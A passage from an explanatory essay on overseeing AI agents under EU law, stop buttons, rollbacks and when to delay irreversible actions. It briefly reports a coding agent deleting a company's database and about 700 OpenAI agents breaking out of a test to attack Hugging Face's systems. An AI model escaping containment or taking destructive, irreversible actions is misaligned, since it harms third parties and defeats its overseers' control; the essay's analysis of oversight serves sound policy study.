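- interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

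Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the duty as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) also argues that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and that rubber-stamping the output is not oversight. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), holding a risky action for approval is one way to comply, but sending every action to a person would satisfy the law's wording while defeating its purpose, because reviewers soon tire.

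In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) connect these duties to irreversibility. The provider has to assess the system's risks. If the permanence of an action's effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing the action afterwards is not enough. In that case the Act requires ways to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before the action. Their examples of irreversible actions include emailing outsiders, making payments and changing production databases.

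Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants and tell the unsuccessful ones that the post has gone to someone else. A manager can review and change the ranking a week later, but once another person has signed a contract, the review can't easily give the job to an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected. On Nannini and colleagues' reading, the provider could rely on later review for the ranking, but would need a check before the job offer if its assessment found the remaining risk unacceptable.

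They also suggest a way to reduce the delay such checks cause. While the offer waits for approval, the software would hold only the actions that depend on it, such as the rejections. The agent could keep arranging interviews for other posts, and the software would reassess the held actions before running them.

This interpretation is persuasive but has no official standing, and as of April 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. It also doesn't require approval for every irreversible action, because the duty depends on the provider's own assessment of the risk. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

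Baum and colleagues argue that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't enough, effective oversight may also require work before the agent starts. On that view, a provider would have to design the system so that users can set the agent's purposes and boundaries beforehand.

Article 14's biggest limitation is that it covers only high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents classifies recruitment agents as high-risk but lists other duties for coding agents. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would therefore probably have fallen outside Article 14, even though the deletion looked permanent at the time. The Act categorizes systems mainly by their use, but an agent with a harmless purpose can still have access to something irreplaceable.

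Other EU law applies after harm has occurred. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, under which producers must pay for damage caused by defective software whether or not they were careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. These rules should help victims win compensation and may deter some carelessness among firms that can afford to pay.

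### Stop buttons and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the powers listed in Article 14 will work on agents. They argue that someone has to specify beforehand which events will trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. Article 14 also assumes that people can follow an agent's actions in real time, but agents may work too fast for that.

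The argument about rollbacks is strong for disclosures and payments, but weaker for an agent that edits files under version control, because the earlier versions can be restored. The argument about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. Summer Yue could see that she should stop her email agent without having predicted how it would fail, but she needed a working switch and enough time to use it.

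They also find a gap between the duties of the company that provides a system and those of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The provider has to design oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put them into practice. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if serious risks appear, and assign oversight to competent people with enough authority. A hospital might therefore appoint a trained employee, as the law requires, and still leave the agent's approval gate switched off.

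Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different companies separately classified about 1,400 reported incidents, of which Perez kept 1,213. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. This figure probably overstates the failure rate, because an incident that someone stops early is less likely to cause enough harm to be reported. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while those involving economic, social or informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority. Perez also examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance, and only seven contained binding requirements to be able to stop a system.

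Even a visible, working stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Anyone there was allowed to press the marked button, but passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

The person who can stop an AI agent may not know that anything is wrong. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An emergency stop at OpenAI could have halted the agents, but Hugging Face didn't know to ask OpenAI for one. This supports Perez's proposal that every organisation with the power to halt an agent, including those that run the infrastructure,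 should have a duty to maintain that power.

A stop can also cause harm. Pressing an escalator's stop button for no reason may make passengers fall, and a chemical plant has to shut down in a particular order. "Safe state" in Article 14 therefore needs a separate definition for each system. For an agent that controls a drug pump, the safe state might be to keep the pump running at the last approved rate, because stopping the drug could kill the patient.

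### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

Lawmakers could instead sort harms by whether anyone can repair them. One author proposed such a rule in 2026 under the name Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions:

- **Non-restorability.** Nobody can return the affected system to a state that works as well as it did before.
- **Relational depth.** The harm changes whom people trust or believe, or an institution's standing, across many decisions.
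- **Distributional diffusion.** The harm spreads through networks faster than any central correction can contain or reverse it.

Harms that cross the baseline call for precautions built into the system's design, such as delays or human review when the system is uncertain. Permanent but local harms fall under *strict liability*, which makes whoever is responsible pay even if they were not careless. Ordinary product-safety law covers repairable harms. The rule leaves job losses from automation to economic policy because the system causing them is working as intended.

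A flood of fabricated accusations against election officials would meet all three conditions, and the rule sensibly assigns it to prevention. A fatal overdose from an infusion pump meets the first condition but probably not the second, because it changes few people's trust in anything beyond that hospital. It doesn't meet the third, because an overdose in one patient does not spread to others. The rule therefore assigns the death to strict liability, although a hard limit on the pump could have prevented it at little cost.

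One possible reply is that strict liability gives the hospital a reason to install the limit. But this works only if the hospital can pay and expects a claim to succeed, and it does not help the patient who has died. Published model weights raise another problem. Releasing the weights of a model that can help people make a biological weapon is permanent, and copies spread quickly, but nobody's trust in anything has to change before the first attack. The release therefore fails the second condition while prevention is still possible.

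Requiring all three conditions therefore makes the rule too narrow a test of when to prevent harm. The third condition is still useful because it applies the timing test to a whole society. A correction to a false story has to reach people before they act on the story, so a newspaper that publishes one a week later may be too late, even if every reader believes the correction.

### When blocking causes the permanent harm

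Blocking an action can cause harm as permanent as allowing it. *Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy* (Kumar and colleagues, 2006) examined patients with septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. During the first six hours, each hour of delay in giving an effective drug was associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6 percentage points.

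Suppose a hospital holds every antibiotic order for an hour while a pharmacist checks it, and the check prevents one death in every 1,000 orders. If the delay itself causes the fall in survival that Kumar and colleagues observed, holding the orders of 1,000 patients with septic shock would prevent one death and cause about 76. Their study did not assign patients to different delays, so the true number of deaths from the delay could be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the hold to be worthwhile. Hospitals commonly let staff give an urgent first dose and have the pharmacist check the order afterwards. For a routine prescription that the patient will start tomorrow, an hour's hold does almost no harm.

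Ships face a similar problem. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 24 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds. If ten arrive together and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception, she can approve only five in time. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive therefore let human-supervised weapons select and engage targets by themselves to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response. It did not let these weapons select people as targets, which limited the harm from a wrong decision.

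A defence system that fires too readily can kill the wrong people. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators believed they were under attack. The operators took part in the decision to fire, but they had very little time to question the classification, and waiting might have killed them if it had been correct.

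Operators therefore have to compare the miss rate with the false-alarm rate for each use, and count the deaths that each kind of error causes. A commander can also decide before the emergency which area to defend and how friendly aircraft will identify themselves, so that fewer decisions remain for the last 80 seconds.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards. Waiting keeps both choices open, and people may learn something that changes their decision. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping both choices open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. An analysis omits this value if it only compares the average benefits and costs of developing now.

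Suppose the company from the earlier examples wants to publish its customers' conversations, with the names removed, for researchers to use. Publishing this year would bring in £20,000 before next year. By then, a privacy test will have shown whether outsiders can identify the customers. There is a 60 per cent chance that they can't, in which case public data would be worth a further £100,000, and a 40 per cent chance that they can, in which case it would cost the company and its customers £120,000.

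If the company publishes now, the expected value is £20,000 + 0.6 × £100,000 − 0.4 × £120,000 = £32,000, compared with nothing if it never publishes. If it waits for the test, it can publish only if the data turn out to be safe. It gives up the first £20,000 but avoids the possible loss, so waiting is worth 0.6 × £100,000 = £60,000, which is £28,000 more than publishing now.

If the company had to make next year's decision without the test result, it would publish, with an expected value of £12,000. Being able to decide after the test is therefore worth £60,000 − £12,000 = £48,000. This option value is the most the company should give up in the first year to wait. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

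| Situation | Publish now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £32,000 | £60,000 | Wait |
| The test reveals nothing | £32,000 | £12,000 | Publish now |
| The first year is worth £60,000 instead of £20,000 | £72,000 | £60,000 | Publish now |
| The company can recall every copy next year at no cost | £80,000 | £60,000 | Publish now |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that nobody will need the data next year | £26,000 | £30,000 | Wait, by a small margin |

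In the last row, having the data public next year brings no gain or loss if nobody needs them by then. Waiting is still better, but only by £4,000, because the company may miss the only year when the data are useful, and that loss is permanent too. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because only one of their two choices is irreversible. A doctor treating septic shock has no reversible choice, since the patient may die while she waits for a test result. She has to compare two permanent harms and ask whether the result could arrive in time to change her decision.

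An approval gate that holds an agent's email for ten minutes helps only if someone uses that time to check the recipient and the attachment. If the reviewer approves every email without reading it, the gate delays the emails but doesn't catch mistakes.
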